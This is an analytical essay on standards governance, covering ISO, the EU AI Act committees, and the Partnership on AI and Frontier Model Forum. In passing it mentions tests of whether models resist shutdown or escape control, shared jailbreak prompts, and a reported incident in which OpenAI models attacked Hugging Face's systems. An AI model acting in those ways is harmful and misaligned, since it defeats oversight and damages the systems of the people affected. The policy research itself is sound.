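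Büthe and Mattli attribute this to how well each country's institutions fit ISO's. In Germany, one body, DIN, coordinates the work and speaks for the country. The United States has many competing private organisations, some of which sell their own standards worldwide. ANSI, the national member, has to assemble a common position from them, and it hands most of its ISO secretariats to industry organisations. *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology*, the ISO chapter of Büthe and Mattli's book, argues that ISO's procedures reward early involvement that nobody at home contests. Their summary of the research, *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), says that influence depends on learning about the agenda early and speaking with one voice. Büthe and Witte (2011) similarly conclude that Germany often has the advantage over the United States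 in international standards, though they see merits in both systems.

The mechanism makes sense, because a firm that hears of a project in its first month can propose the starting text, while one that hears at the enquiry stage can only send comments. But the survey relies on firms' own reports, and it covers only the United States and Europe, at a time when China had few secretariats. It cannot show whether a poor country with a well-organised standards body would do equally well. Low-income countries often have a single public body, which should make it easy to present a united position, yet they still have little influence.

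American firms also have an alternative to ISO. ASTM International, which began in 1898 as an American society for testing materials, has nearly 13,000 active standards, and more than 140 countries use some of them. A company that loses an argument in ISO may still win customers with an ASTM standard, while most developing countries have no comparable alternative.

### The agreement with Europe

In June 1991 ISO signed the Vienna Agreement with the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), whose members must adopt its standards nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Europe was then building its single market and needed common standards quickly. The agreement was meant to avoid duplicate work, and it lets the two bodies vote on one text in parallel. CEN-CENELEC's *Introduction to the Vienna Agreement* (2026) states the rule as "ISO lead by preference, CEN lead possible".

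When CEN leads, its committee writes the draft, and ISO members outside Europe can comment and vote on it. CEN commits to responding adequately to their comments. Non-European countries therefore first see the text after European experts have settled its structure. Because each country has its own vote, Europe's national bodies can together cast more than thirty votes in ISO, while the United States casts one.

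According to *20th anniversary of Vienna Agreement*, CEN was leading more than 160 joint projects in 2011, about one in six, and ISO was leading more than 810, so most of the joint work went from ISO into Europe. By mid-2023, about 34 percent of CEN's active standards were identical to ISO's. These shared standards benefit everybody who sells to Europe, but no other region has the same route into ISO. ANSI's *FAQs on the Vienna Agreement* notes that ISO's agreements with the Arab and Pan-American standards organisations generally cover only the exchange of information.

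### Sixty-five years of support for poorer members

ISO started correcting the imbalance early, creating a committee on developing country matters, DEVCO, in 1961 and adding a cheaper membership category in 1968. DEVCO advises ISO's governing council, according to the terms of reference in iTeh's *ISO/DEVCO*, and the council takes the decisions. In 2024, the council had twenty national seats in four groups. *第124回 ISO理事会 報告* (中川, 2024), a Japanese briefing, lists the first group as France, the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and China, which are also the six largest holders of secretariats.

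Developing countries make up about three-quarters of ISO's members. Even if every high-income member were a full member, at least 70 of the 130 full members would come from other countries. No small group of founders can veto developing countries' requests, as the seven could in the invented vote, but these countries lack people to send to meetings.

ISO therefore pays for some delegates from developing countries to attend meetings that matter to their national priorities, and offers additional places to the least developed countries. It also pairs members through twinning, in which a richer country's standards body shares a role, such as chair or secretary, with a partner from a poorer country, who learns the job by doing it. In 2023, 89 percent of ISO's technical meetings were virtual or hybrid. CEN-CENELEC's *The World Bank dedicates flagship publication to standards* (2026) says this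 has reduced travel costs, but a delegate still needs an employer willing to pay for the hours.

ISO spends little on training and support. Its *Shaping the future through standards* reports 2.7 million Swiss francs in 2024, about 5.5 percent of revenue, or roughly 24,000 francs for each member outside the high-income group. ISO admitted in its plan for 2016 to 2020 that "significant gaps" remained, and it says in its plan for 2026 to 2030 that developing countries still need stronger representation despite longstanding efforts. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2025* estimates that developing countries sit, on average, on less than a third of ISO's technical committees.

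World Bank researchers analysed the records of every standard ISO has published and found that each additional country on a committee was associated with about three more days of work. Standards from committees with a secretariat in a high-income country appeared three to four months sooner, which equals the difference associated with 30 to 40 extra countries. These are correlations, and committees in poorer countries may handle harder subjects. Still, they suggest that adding members slows a committee only slightly, and that a body that wants to publish quickly has a reason to keep its secretariats in high-income countries.

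### ISO 26000: six groups instead of one delegation

ISO's most ambitious attempt at wider participation was ISO 26000, a guide to the social responsibility of organisations. It covers labour practices, human rights, the environment, consumer protection and corruption, which are far from technical subjects such as screw threads. ISO's consumer policy committee raised the idea in 2001, and many governments, unions and employers doubted that ISO should take on the subject.

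Before drafting of the social responsibility standard began, ISO settled the most divisive question, which was whether companies could be certified against it. Outside auditors can certify companies against ISO's best-selling standards, such as ISO 9001 on quality management. In June 2004 ISO's technical management board decided that the new standard would offer only guidance. Employers feared the expense of audits, and unions did not want private auditors to judge whether a company respected workers' rights. In 2005 ISO also promised the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, that the text would be consistent with the agency's labour conventions.

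The working group first met in Salvador, Brazil, in March 2005. The Brazilian and Swedish standards bodies led it jointly, with a Brazilian chair and a Swedish vice-chair. Each country could send one expert from each of six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed category of consultants, researchers and others. An employer and a trade unionist from the same country could argue against each other in the meeting, whereas an ordinary ISO delegation has to settle such differences beforehand. The working group grew to 450 experts and 210 observers from 42 international organisations and 99 countries, most of them developing.

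ISO published the standard in November 2010, five years and eight months after the first meeting. ISO's business management committees, with about ten countries each, have taken an average of 2.7 years on projects begun since 2015. At three days for each extra country, 89 more would add about nine months, if the pattern holds for a group that large. The most likely causes of the remaining difference of more than two years are the subject and the need to satisfy six groups at once.

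In the final vote, 66 countries were in favour, five against and 11 abstained. Cuba, India, Luxembourg, Turkey and the United States voted no.

Critics can point to places where broad participation weakened the text. Earlier drafts listed sexual orientation among the grounds on which organisations should not discriminate. After objections, mainly from Arab countries, the final version refers to "personal relationships" instead. The document is more than a hundred pages long and contains recommendations, not requirements, so a company can claim to follow it without anyone being able to prove otherwise.

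The ban on certification is weaker evidence for this criticism, because the management board imposed it before the six groups existed. A narrower group of employers would probably have wanted the ban too. The board had to consider whether unions, employers and the labour agency would take part at all, and a certifiable standard might have driven some of them away.

Broad participation made the guide widely acceptable. More than 80 countries have adopted it as a national standard, including many that would have been suspicious of a text written by rich countries' companies. But adopting a non-binding document is easy, so the number of adoptions is weak evidence of how companies behave. Broad participation also brought labour and human rights norms into an organisation that engineers and manufacturers had dominated. A committee of industry delegates would probably not have covered those norms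 in such detail.

People who wanted certification got it through national standards. Denmark and Austria each published one based on ISO 26000, and auditors can certify companies against it. ISO did not extend the six-group structure to its ordinary committees, where each country still has one delegation and its national body chooses the members.

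## The committees writing AI standards

Two committees write formal standards for AI, and both rely on national delegations rather than the six groups that drafted ISO 26000. ISO and the IEC created SC 42 in 2017 to write international standards, and the United States provides its secretariat. CEN and its sister body for electrical standards, CENELEC, created JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the law that became the EU's AI Act. Both committees' standards are voluntary, but the AI Act gives companies a strong reason to follow JTC 21's.

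Companies hold many of the leading posts in SC 42. In early 2025 its chair was a vice president in the research arm of the Chinese technology company Huawei, according to *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of SC 42's working groups. Sebastian Hallensleben chaired JTC 21 at the time, and the Commission put that committee's size at more than 200 experts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads its working group on risk and quality management.

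When the Commission chose who would write Europe's standards, it left out ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had become dominant there. In CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies it chose, national standards bodies vote, which should have limited the influence of any one company. But a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies.

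### What a recognised standard does for a company

The AI Act's most detailed rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or critical infrastructure. They require companies, for example, to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an "acceptable" level. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has pointed out that such terms are ambiguous. Lawmakers left standards bodies to work out what companies should do in practice.

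The European Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request, they draft the text, and the Commission checks the result against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to show that the system breaks the law. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then work out and defend its own reading of words like "acceptable". Most companies will probably follow the standard, and most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance.

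Earlier European standards of this kind covered matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, French academics cited by Corporate Europe Observatory, say the AI Act is the first law to use such standards to certify respect for fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) asked how anyone can translate human rights into a technical standard.

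### Missed deadlines and a postponed law

In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on ten subjects by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Twenty-three months was optimistic for ten new subjects, since ISO's business management committees take longer than that on average to complete a single project.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of "already-active experts" that would finish six of the most delayed drafts, with the standards due by the end of 2026. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members feared this would undermine consensus. The decision also favoured people already involved, because anyone who had not yet joined could not help finish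 those drafts.

In mid-2026 the EU's governments and Parliament amended the Act, partly because the standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and education, originally due in August 2026, will apply from December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028, a year later than planned.

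So far the Commission has recognised one standard, EN 18286, on how AI providers should manage quality. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, it took effect on 14 October 2026. The other standards were still in development a week later, ten weeks before the new target.

### Counting the experts

CEN and CENELEC do not publish lists of participants, and under their code of conduct, experts may not reveal who else was in a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for mentions of JTC 21, adding others whom colleagues named in posts, and checking conference profiles.

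| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms. But most of those firms had one person each, while Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four.

The count covers at most about 70 percent of the experts and relies on what they say about themselves. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias in this, but consultants gain more than civil servants from advertising committee work on LinkedIn, so the true corporate share may be lower.

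A questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness sent to members in March 2025 gave a different result. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months earlier, the Commission had acknowledged in written answers to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority (European Commission, 2025).

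The two surveys' results may differ mainly because of how consultants were classified. If the 24 consultants in the table count as independent, the share outside industry rises from 45 to 62 percent. Whether they should count as independent depends on who pays them, which consultants do not have to disclose. The questionnaire's results are on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check its classifications.

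Both surveys count individual participants, but national delegations cast the votes. Each country's standards body forms its position in a "mirror committee", and some bodies publish their committee's membership. Industry makes up more than half of the French committee and civil society 4 percent. The British committee, which still takes part in European work, has two civil society members out of 89. In the Dutch committee, 30 of the 52 members come from industry. These lists are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles, though they cover only three countries.

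Even with a membership list, it is hard to tell who does the work. An officer in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people follow the drafts and at most five write them. Another expert recalled people from seven countries giving much the same opinion, and said they all had the same manager. Both spoke anonymously, but a former representative of the European consumer organisation BEUC described the same pattern on the record.

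### Expertise, cost and an open door

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that only people who build AI systems know enough to turn legal requirements into technical ones. Companies are also the main users of the standards. When Corporate Europe Observatory proposed applying the rules for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, to the standards committees, the Commission replied that this would exclude every provider of AI systems. That is a good argument against excluding companies, but it doesn't explain why their names should be secret.

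Companies also have a reasonable case for keeping European standards close to SC 42's. A firm that sells in fifty countries would rather meet one standard than several, and many of its customers would prefer that too. The Vienna Agreement favours keeping the two sets of standards close if the international text suits European law.

Defenders of the system add that anyone can apply to join through a national body. Luxembourg's standards institute, ILNAS, offers local organisations access to both JTC 21 and SC 42 through a single national committee (*AI Act and Standardization*, 2026). But participating takes time and money. One expert from a non-profit waited nine months for access to documents. Participants usually pay for their own travel, and national bodies charge membership fees that matter little to a multinational.

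European law has tried to correct the imbalance since 2012. It gives four organisations, representing small firms, consumers, the environment and workers, a right to take part without a vote. The EU gives them about €4.2 million a year in total for their work on all standards, not only those for AI. ETUC, the workers' organisation, receives €366,000 of that, and Giorgi says following the AI work is a full-time job. The four have no automatic right to attend SC 42, where much of the text originates.

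JTC 21 added the inclusiveness task group in January 2023, at the request of ETUC and Small Business Standards. The group publishes ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which had about 500 subscribers when CEN and CENELEC told the Ombudsman that their efforts went beyond what was customary for other standards. This is layering, since the new group and its newsletter did not change the national votes.

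Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to ensure that experts' employers, consultants' clients and meeting minutes were made public. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal lists it, so the public's right to see the law does not extend to drafts or minutes. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in a letter to the Commission that the EU's highest court had not settled that point (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026).

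The European Ombudsman issued her decision on 25 November 2026, sixteen months after the complaint. The decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the standards properly before approving them. She also suggested ways to make the process more transparent, but the Commission may decline them.

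### Two standards on one subject

If a committee's members decide its threat model, a different committee should produce a different threat model. Comparing SC 42 and JTC 21 is a test of this, because both have written a standard on how a company should manage its AI systems, and Marta Janczarski, a Microsoft employee, edited the work in both.

SC 42 published its AI management system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, in 2023. The standard treats risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. Suppose a hiring tool earns its maker €2 million a year but unfairly rejects some applicants, at an expected cost of €200,000 in legal claims. If only the risk to the maker counts, the tool is worth selling. Under the Act, the maker's profit does not offset the harm to the applicants.

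Companies, many of them American, pushed JTC 21 to adopt the international standard, according to an expert who sat on both committees. The Commission judged it unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through it line by line and keep what fitted the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says the argument delayed the start of the work by more than a year. Some of its interviewees suspected that companies wanted the delay but offered no proof.

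The result was EN 18286. Its title limits it to "EU AI Act regulatory purposes", and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as part of a suite of standards for complying with the Act. The European text took a different approach even though it had the same editor, which suggests that the law mattered more than the choice of editor.

The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 also had members that SC 42 lacked. The consumer body ANEC contributed from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. But the Commission's refusal of ISO/IEC 42001 is documented, and no one has linked a particular clause of EN 18286 to ANEC.

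SC 42 inherited its definition of risk from people who were not thinking about AI, because ISO and the IEC expect their committees to use a common one. SC 42's membership explains the definition's survival better than its origin. An expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21 said that nobody challenged it in SC 42 until the problem surfaced in JTC 21. Trade unions and consumer groups, the groups most likely to object, had no automatic place in SC 42.

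The same expert blamed company lobbying for another weakness, that SC 42's standards often contain recommendations where Europe needs requirements. This is plausible, since requirements cost companies money. But standards written for countries with very different laws would probably contain fewer requirements even without lobbying.

SC 42's early start still influences the European work. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 were highly similar to international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found named editors for seven of the international texts, and six of those editors worked for companies.

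### Subjects nobody requested

The Commission's request set JTC 21's agenda, so most of the subjects below came from officials rather than from the committee's members.

| Subject | Who put it on the agenda | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | Commission, after SC 42 had written its own standard | Recognised in October |
| Risk management | Commission | In development |
| Data quality, record keeping, transparency, human oversight | Commission | In development |
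| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Commission | In development |
| Conformity assessment | Commission | In development |
| Catastrophic misuse | Not in the request | No request |
| Loss of control | Not in the request | No request |

The request does not list bias separately, but the work on data quality has to address it. The committee's catalogue, in iTeh Standards' *CEN/CLC/JTC 21*, also includes a document on bias in decisions people make with the help of AI.

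The request covers human oversight, meaning that a person can supervise a system used for, say, hiring or medical diagnosis. This does not include testing whether a highly capable model would resist being switched off, and nothing in the request concerns models that help someone make a biological weapon.

The most likely reason is the date of the original proposal. The Commission's 2021 draft of the Act focused on uses of AI, and the Council and Parliament added rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, during the negotiations. By then JTC 21 had existed for some time, and the Commission had based its request for standards on its original proposal.

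The request's early date could explain the gap in 2023, but not in 2025, when the Commission rewrote the request and again limited it to high-risk systems. By October 2026 the Commission had still not asked for standards on general-purpose models. It relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter covers weapons and loss of control. Independent chairs, including Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting and met the companies that make the models in workshops that other groups could not attend. Companies that follow the code are not presumed to comply with the law, as they would be if they followed a recognised standard.

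More trade unionists or academics in JTC 21 would therefore not have put catastrophic misuse on its agenda. Companies may still have influenced this gap through lawmakers rather than through committee seats, since they lobbied hard over general-purpose models while the Act was under negotiation. The companies that build the most capable models also discuss these dangers in bodies of their own.

Immature science is another possible explanation for the lack of a standard on loss of control. A standard usually records methods that specialists already accept, and they have no agreed test for whether a model would escape human control. But they also disagree about how much bias is acceptable, and JTC 21 has to write about bias anyway. The state of the science may therefore explain what a standard contains better than it explains why one doesn't exist.

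Where measurement is difficult, committees tend to prescribe steps for a company to follow rather than results to achieve. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, said that a company can complete every step and the harm may still be there. Hallensleben also accepted that such standards make outcomes harder to enforce.

Standards that prescribe steps rather than numerical limits also suit companies, which can often keep their existing procedures. Shrishak said that drafting often starts with a blank page and an open call for contributions, so a company with a written policy can shape the draft from the start. Scientific difficulty and corporate influence would therefore lead to the same kind of standard. To tell which was responsible, someone would have to show that companies had blocked a numerical limit that independent experts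 thought they could measure. That evidence would also meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test for an avoidable error.

### Reopening a published standard

Judging by EN 18286, a draft revision that nobody seriously disputes would take roughly a year to gain legal effect. The draft of that standard, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to national members for comment in October 2025. They finished voting on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the Commission recognised the standard four months later.

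The process took 41 months from the Commission's request in May 2023. It would have taken less than two and a half years if the committee had not lost a year or more over ISO/IEC 42001. A revision that reopens an equally divisive question, such as the meaning of risk, could easily need three years or more. The speed-up of October 2025 might shorten that, but fewer people would have time to object.

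The old text would normally stay in force during a revision. Companies that had built their procedures around it would have a reason to defend it, and they could afford to send experts to every meeting. A body like ETUC would have to fit another long project in with all the other standards it follows.

Critics and the EU itself also have ways around the committee. A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a recognised standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the standard's legal effect. The Commission can also write its own rules, called common specifications, when standards are missing or inadequate. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports that two academics, Yeung and Shaw, want this to become the normal route for politically contested digital products.

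The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans for common specifications but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Withdrawing a standard can be quicker than rewriting it, but companies would then have no recognised way to comply, and a shortage of standards has already delayed the law once.

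## The Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI

Large AI companies founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 and the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and both deal with the dangers of the companies' own products. The Partnership gave half of its board seats to outsiders within four months. The Forum admits only companies that can build or deploy the most capable models. Five of the Forum's six members also belong to the Partnership. Because the two bodies have mostly the same powerful members but different founding rules, comparing them is close to the best available test of how founding rules affect such institutions.

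### A board split in half

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016, and Apple formally joined in January 2017. Six directors from outside these companies joined the board at the same time. According to Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI*, they came from OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union, a charitable foundation, a scientific society, a university and an economics think tank. The Partnership's *Transparency and Governance* states that the bylaws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors.

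If a board of twelve decides by simple majority, a proposal needs seven votes, so either half of the board can block a proposal but cannot pass one alone. This applies to admitting new partners, since the board must approve every application. The founders also gave up some control over the work. Company money goes into general funds rather than projects the companies choose, and directors do not decide a project's conclusions.

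This correction took four months, compared with eighteen years for ICANN's. The Partnership had no executive director or published work yet, so nobody had to reopen earlier decisions.

The even split between companies and non-profits on the Partnership on AI's board depended on counting OpenAI as a non-profit. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, held OpenAI's seat. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic both helped found the Frontier Model Forum. The count of experts on Europe's AI standards committee similarly depended on how consultants were classified.

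Later in 2017 the Partnership admitted eight more companies and fourteen non-profits, including Human Rights Watch, UNICEF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them from outside business, according to the technology news site VentureBeat (2020).

### Why Access Now resigned

Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI in October 2020 after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it wrote that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had found no sign that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric tools for mass surveillance, and did not expect the Partnership ever to support one.

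The Partnership's members disagreed sharply about facial recognition. The ACLU, Amnesty International and EFF had supported bans, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but had not taken a position on its use.

Its executive director, Terah Lyons, told VentureBeat that changing industry practice takes time and that the Partnership had done only two years of programme work. She said it decided case by case where taking a position would do the most good. She cited Facebook and Microsoft's participation in a deepfake detection contest as evidence of progress. She also said that work on fairness and transparency had influenced companies, but declined to name them.

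Joining a contest is weak evidence that a company has changed its products, so Lyons did not really answer the complaint about influence. Her point about consensus is stronger. A body that included both Amazon and Access Now was unlikely to endorse a ban on facial recognition, however many seats the non-profits had. But the Partnership had taken a firm position against another technology when it opposed using algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial. With facial recognition, however, two founders had sales to lose. The contrast suggests the founders' interests mattered, though two cases cannot prove it.

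Eleven of the fourteen non-profits that joined the Partnership on AI in 2017 are still among the roughly 140 partners listed in its *PAI annual report 2025* (2026). The report also lists the ACLU, but not EFF, Human Rights Watch or Amnesty.

### The Partnership's present work

In 2025 the Partnership published a report on how companies omit workers from their AI disclosures, and guidelines on collecting demographic data to detect discrimination. It also analysed case studies from 18 organisations that support its framework for AI-made media. As part of its policy work, it studied how developers document the impacts of their general-purpose models. Companies supplied 53 percent of its revenue and philanthropy 47 percent.

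The board's membership has shifted somewhat further from the founders. A workers' rights specialist joined in August 2025, and in March 2026 the head of research at the BBC replaced an Apple director as chair. That month Partnership on AI also announced an expert group for a new initiative on the economic effects of AI.

### Four companies and a moving frontier

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023. Their joint statement, published on Google's website as *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large, versatile models that are more capable than the best existing ones. Members had to develop and deploy such models. Taken literally, this rule meant that a company would stop qualifying once a rival's models surpassed its own.

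Amazon and Meta joined ten months later, in May 2024. They had to show that they were "actively building toward or deploying" frontier models, which was already a looser test. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* now defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A company applying in December 2026 would need a model that outperforms those in wide use by December 2025, so it could be about a year behind the leaders. The Forum says it chose a broad definition to include more potential contributors, but no company has joined since Amazon and Meta.

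The founders also promised to set up, within months, an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives." They repeated the promise in October 2023, when Reuters (2023) reported the appointment of the first director, Chris Meserole. More than two years later, Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) listed only a board of six company employees, four of whom had "policy" or "affairs" in their job titles. The absence of an advisory board, which would have given outsiders a small but regular role, is the clearest sign that the group stayed closed to them.

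### Who could join today

According to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, an applicant must now be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of working on safety, and commit to at least three years of participation and payment. The table applies these criteria to three imaginary applicants.

| Criterion | Civil society group | University | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
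| Frontier models at scale | Fails | Almost certainly fails | Passes if its best model is recent enough |
| Safety record | Has no models to review | May do safety research, but releases no such models | Depends on what it publishes and whether its reviews can delay a release |
| Three years of work and fees | Probably too expensive | Possible | Affordable |

The first criterion alone excludes the civil society group and the university, however much they know about AI's effects. They could only help from outside, as experts or grant recipients. The fees would also be an obstacle. Member firms fund the Forum, which had operating revenue of $3 million in its 2025 financial year, an average of $500,000 per member. That is more than the EU gives Europe's trade unions for all their work on standards.

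None of the criteria mentions nationality. A Chinese company would have to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for managing them, and show that its safety reviews can stop a release. It would also have to support outside evaluations and independent research on AI's effects on society. Some Chinese companies might meet these criteria, but they would be joining a body that works partly against Chinese competitors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models.

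### Biology first, then cyber and nuclear risks

The Forum has five workstreams: biological risk, cyber risk, nuclear risk, the security of AI systems, and safety frameworks, which are companies' written rules for handling the most severe risks. It added the nuclear workstream after 2025. Of the 24 briefs, technical reports and research updates in the Forum's *Publications*, which runs to July 2026, five have biology in the title and none has a title about discrimination, jobs or market power.

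The Forum's biology work shows how an agenda can build on itself. The Forum brought biosafety experts together every two months, and their discussions contributed to a classification of tests, a scheme for deciding which results to publish, and a brief on when a model's biological abilities call for stronger safeguards. This gave members a common vocabulary and made later papers on biology easier to produce than a first paper on an unfamiliar subject.

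The Forum's AI Safety Fund is a $12 million research programme paid for by the four founders and philanthropic donors. The first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients. The second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11, for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. One grant helped the non-profit SecureBio build a 322-question test on solving practical problems in virus research, which companies, regulators and academics can now use. Another paid for about 1,000 prompts that test whether models would help with bacterial weapons. The independent Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced its closure in June 2025, and then the Forum took over.

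These results are useful even to people who would have chosen other priorities. A test that independent biologists wrote and regulators can run doesn't depend on trusting the companies.

### Sharing secrets among competitors

The founders assigned the Forum to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information. Twenty months later, in March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats of theft or manipulation, and dangerous capabilities. Examples include prompts that defeat a model's safeguards and signs that a model can act autonomously in harmful ways.

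In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of related prompts and safety procedures. Outsiders cannot check how much these exchanges improved the models. The Forum planned a trial with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. Its original plans for sharing knowledge included civil society, but the members' agreement does not.

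A list of prompts that make a model explain how to grow a virus is dangerous in itself, and no company would send one to 140 partners. That is a good reason to share such secrets through a closed channel, but it does not explain why outsiders have no say in which dangers the Forum studies.

Copying by competitors shows how hard it can be to separate safety from business. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a US House subcommittee that the student gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards, and that attackers can misuse it freely if its developer releases it openly. Both claims are reasonable, but the Forum's members also lose customers to copying. A company body will more easily put a threat on its agenda if it harms both the public and the body's members than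 if the members profit from it.

Companies outside the Forum have a different threat model. In July 2026, Nvidia formed the Open Secure AI Alliance for cybersecurity with at least 37 other companies, including IBM, SpaceX and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The National (2026) reports that Nvidia cited an incident in which OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face's systems. Closed AI tools had blocked part of Hugging Face's investigation, so the company used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Nvidia warned about depending on closed models, while the Forum's director warned about open release, and each position suits the companies behind it.

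### Harms that other groups put first

Critics of the large companies often start from harms that are already happening or from the companies' power. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations, objects that a few corporations are deciding how AI works and who profits from it. Economic effects are among its main areas of work (Pro-Human AI Coalition). The table compares the two company-founded bodies on these and other harms.

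| Harm | Partnership on AI | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, nuclear and cyber attacks | Indirectly, through work on the EU's code of practice | Main subject |
| Loss of human control | Indirectly, through the same code | A brief on monitoring models' reasoning, and part of the sharing agreement |
| Discrimination | Guidelines in 2025 | No publication |
| Effects on workers | Report in 2025, economic initiative in 2026 | No publication |
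| Fabricated media | Framework and case studies | Some grants |
| Companies' concentration of power | No research by 2020, and none in its review of 2025 | No publication |

The Partnership covers discrimination and work, as one would expect from a body with civil society on its board, but neither it nor the Forum has taken up the companies' own power. In 2020 Lyons confirmed that the Partnership had no research or steering committee on that subject, though it had begun an initiative on sharing AI's economic gains. The week before, a House subcommittee had concluded that Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google were monopolies. All four had founding seats on the Partnership's board.

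### Is the Forum's agenda locked in?

The Forum's agenda narrowed after its founding, while only company representatives sat on the board. In 2023 the companies promised to address "a wide range of potential risks" and to support uses of AI against climate change and cancer. The Forum's present mission concentrates on weapons and cyber threats. Amazon and Meta, which had much the same interests as the founders, added no obvious new subject when they joined. This favours membership over the founding text as an explanation for the agenda, but it does not show that any outsider proposed another subject and was turned down.

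A division of labour with the Partnership better explains why the Forum lacks work on discrimination and jobs. The Forum's 2023 announcement praised the Partnership and promised to look for ways to support it. Every Forum member except Anthropic is listed as a partner, so the other five can discuss these harms there. The arrangement disadvantages outsiders, because companies discuss weapons in a small group that exchanges confidential information, but discuss workers and discrimination in a large one where Access Now doubted that anyone was listening.

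Competition law is a third possible influence. Rivals that agree on prices, hiring or market shares risk prosecution, so lawyers would be nervous about six companies meeting to discuss market power or how fast AI should replace staff. The Forum says its system for exchanging information ensures antitrust compliance, and Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what companies may share. But the law does not stop competitors from jointly developing a test for biased hiring tools, and many of them already work on discrimination through the Partnership. They also share information about copying by Chinese companies, which is much closer to ordinary competition, although Meserole said guidance on that subject would be especially valuable.

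Companies' interests are the simplest explanation for the two organizations' silence about concentrated power, because both are silent despite having different founding rules. Legal caution may contribute, but it would not prevent the Partnership from commissioning independent research.

The Forum is not locked in, because its members could easily change course. It has a small budget, and its publications are not binding. Its members have already loosened the definition of a frontier model, added nuclear risk to its agenda and planned to share information with non-members. They could probably create the advisory board in a few months. The agenda has stayed narrow because the people who control it have no strong reason to widen it.

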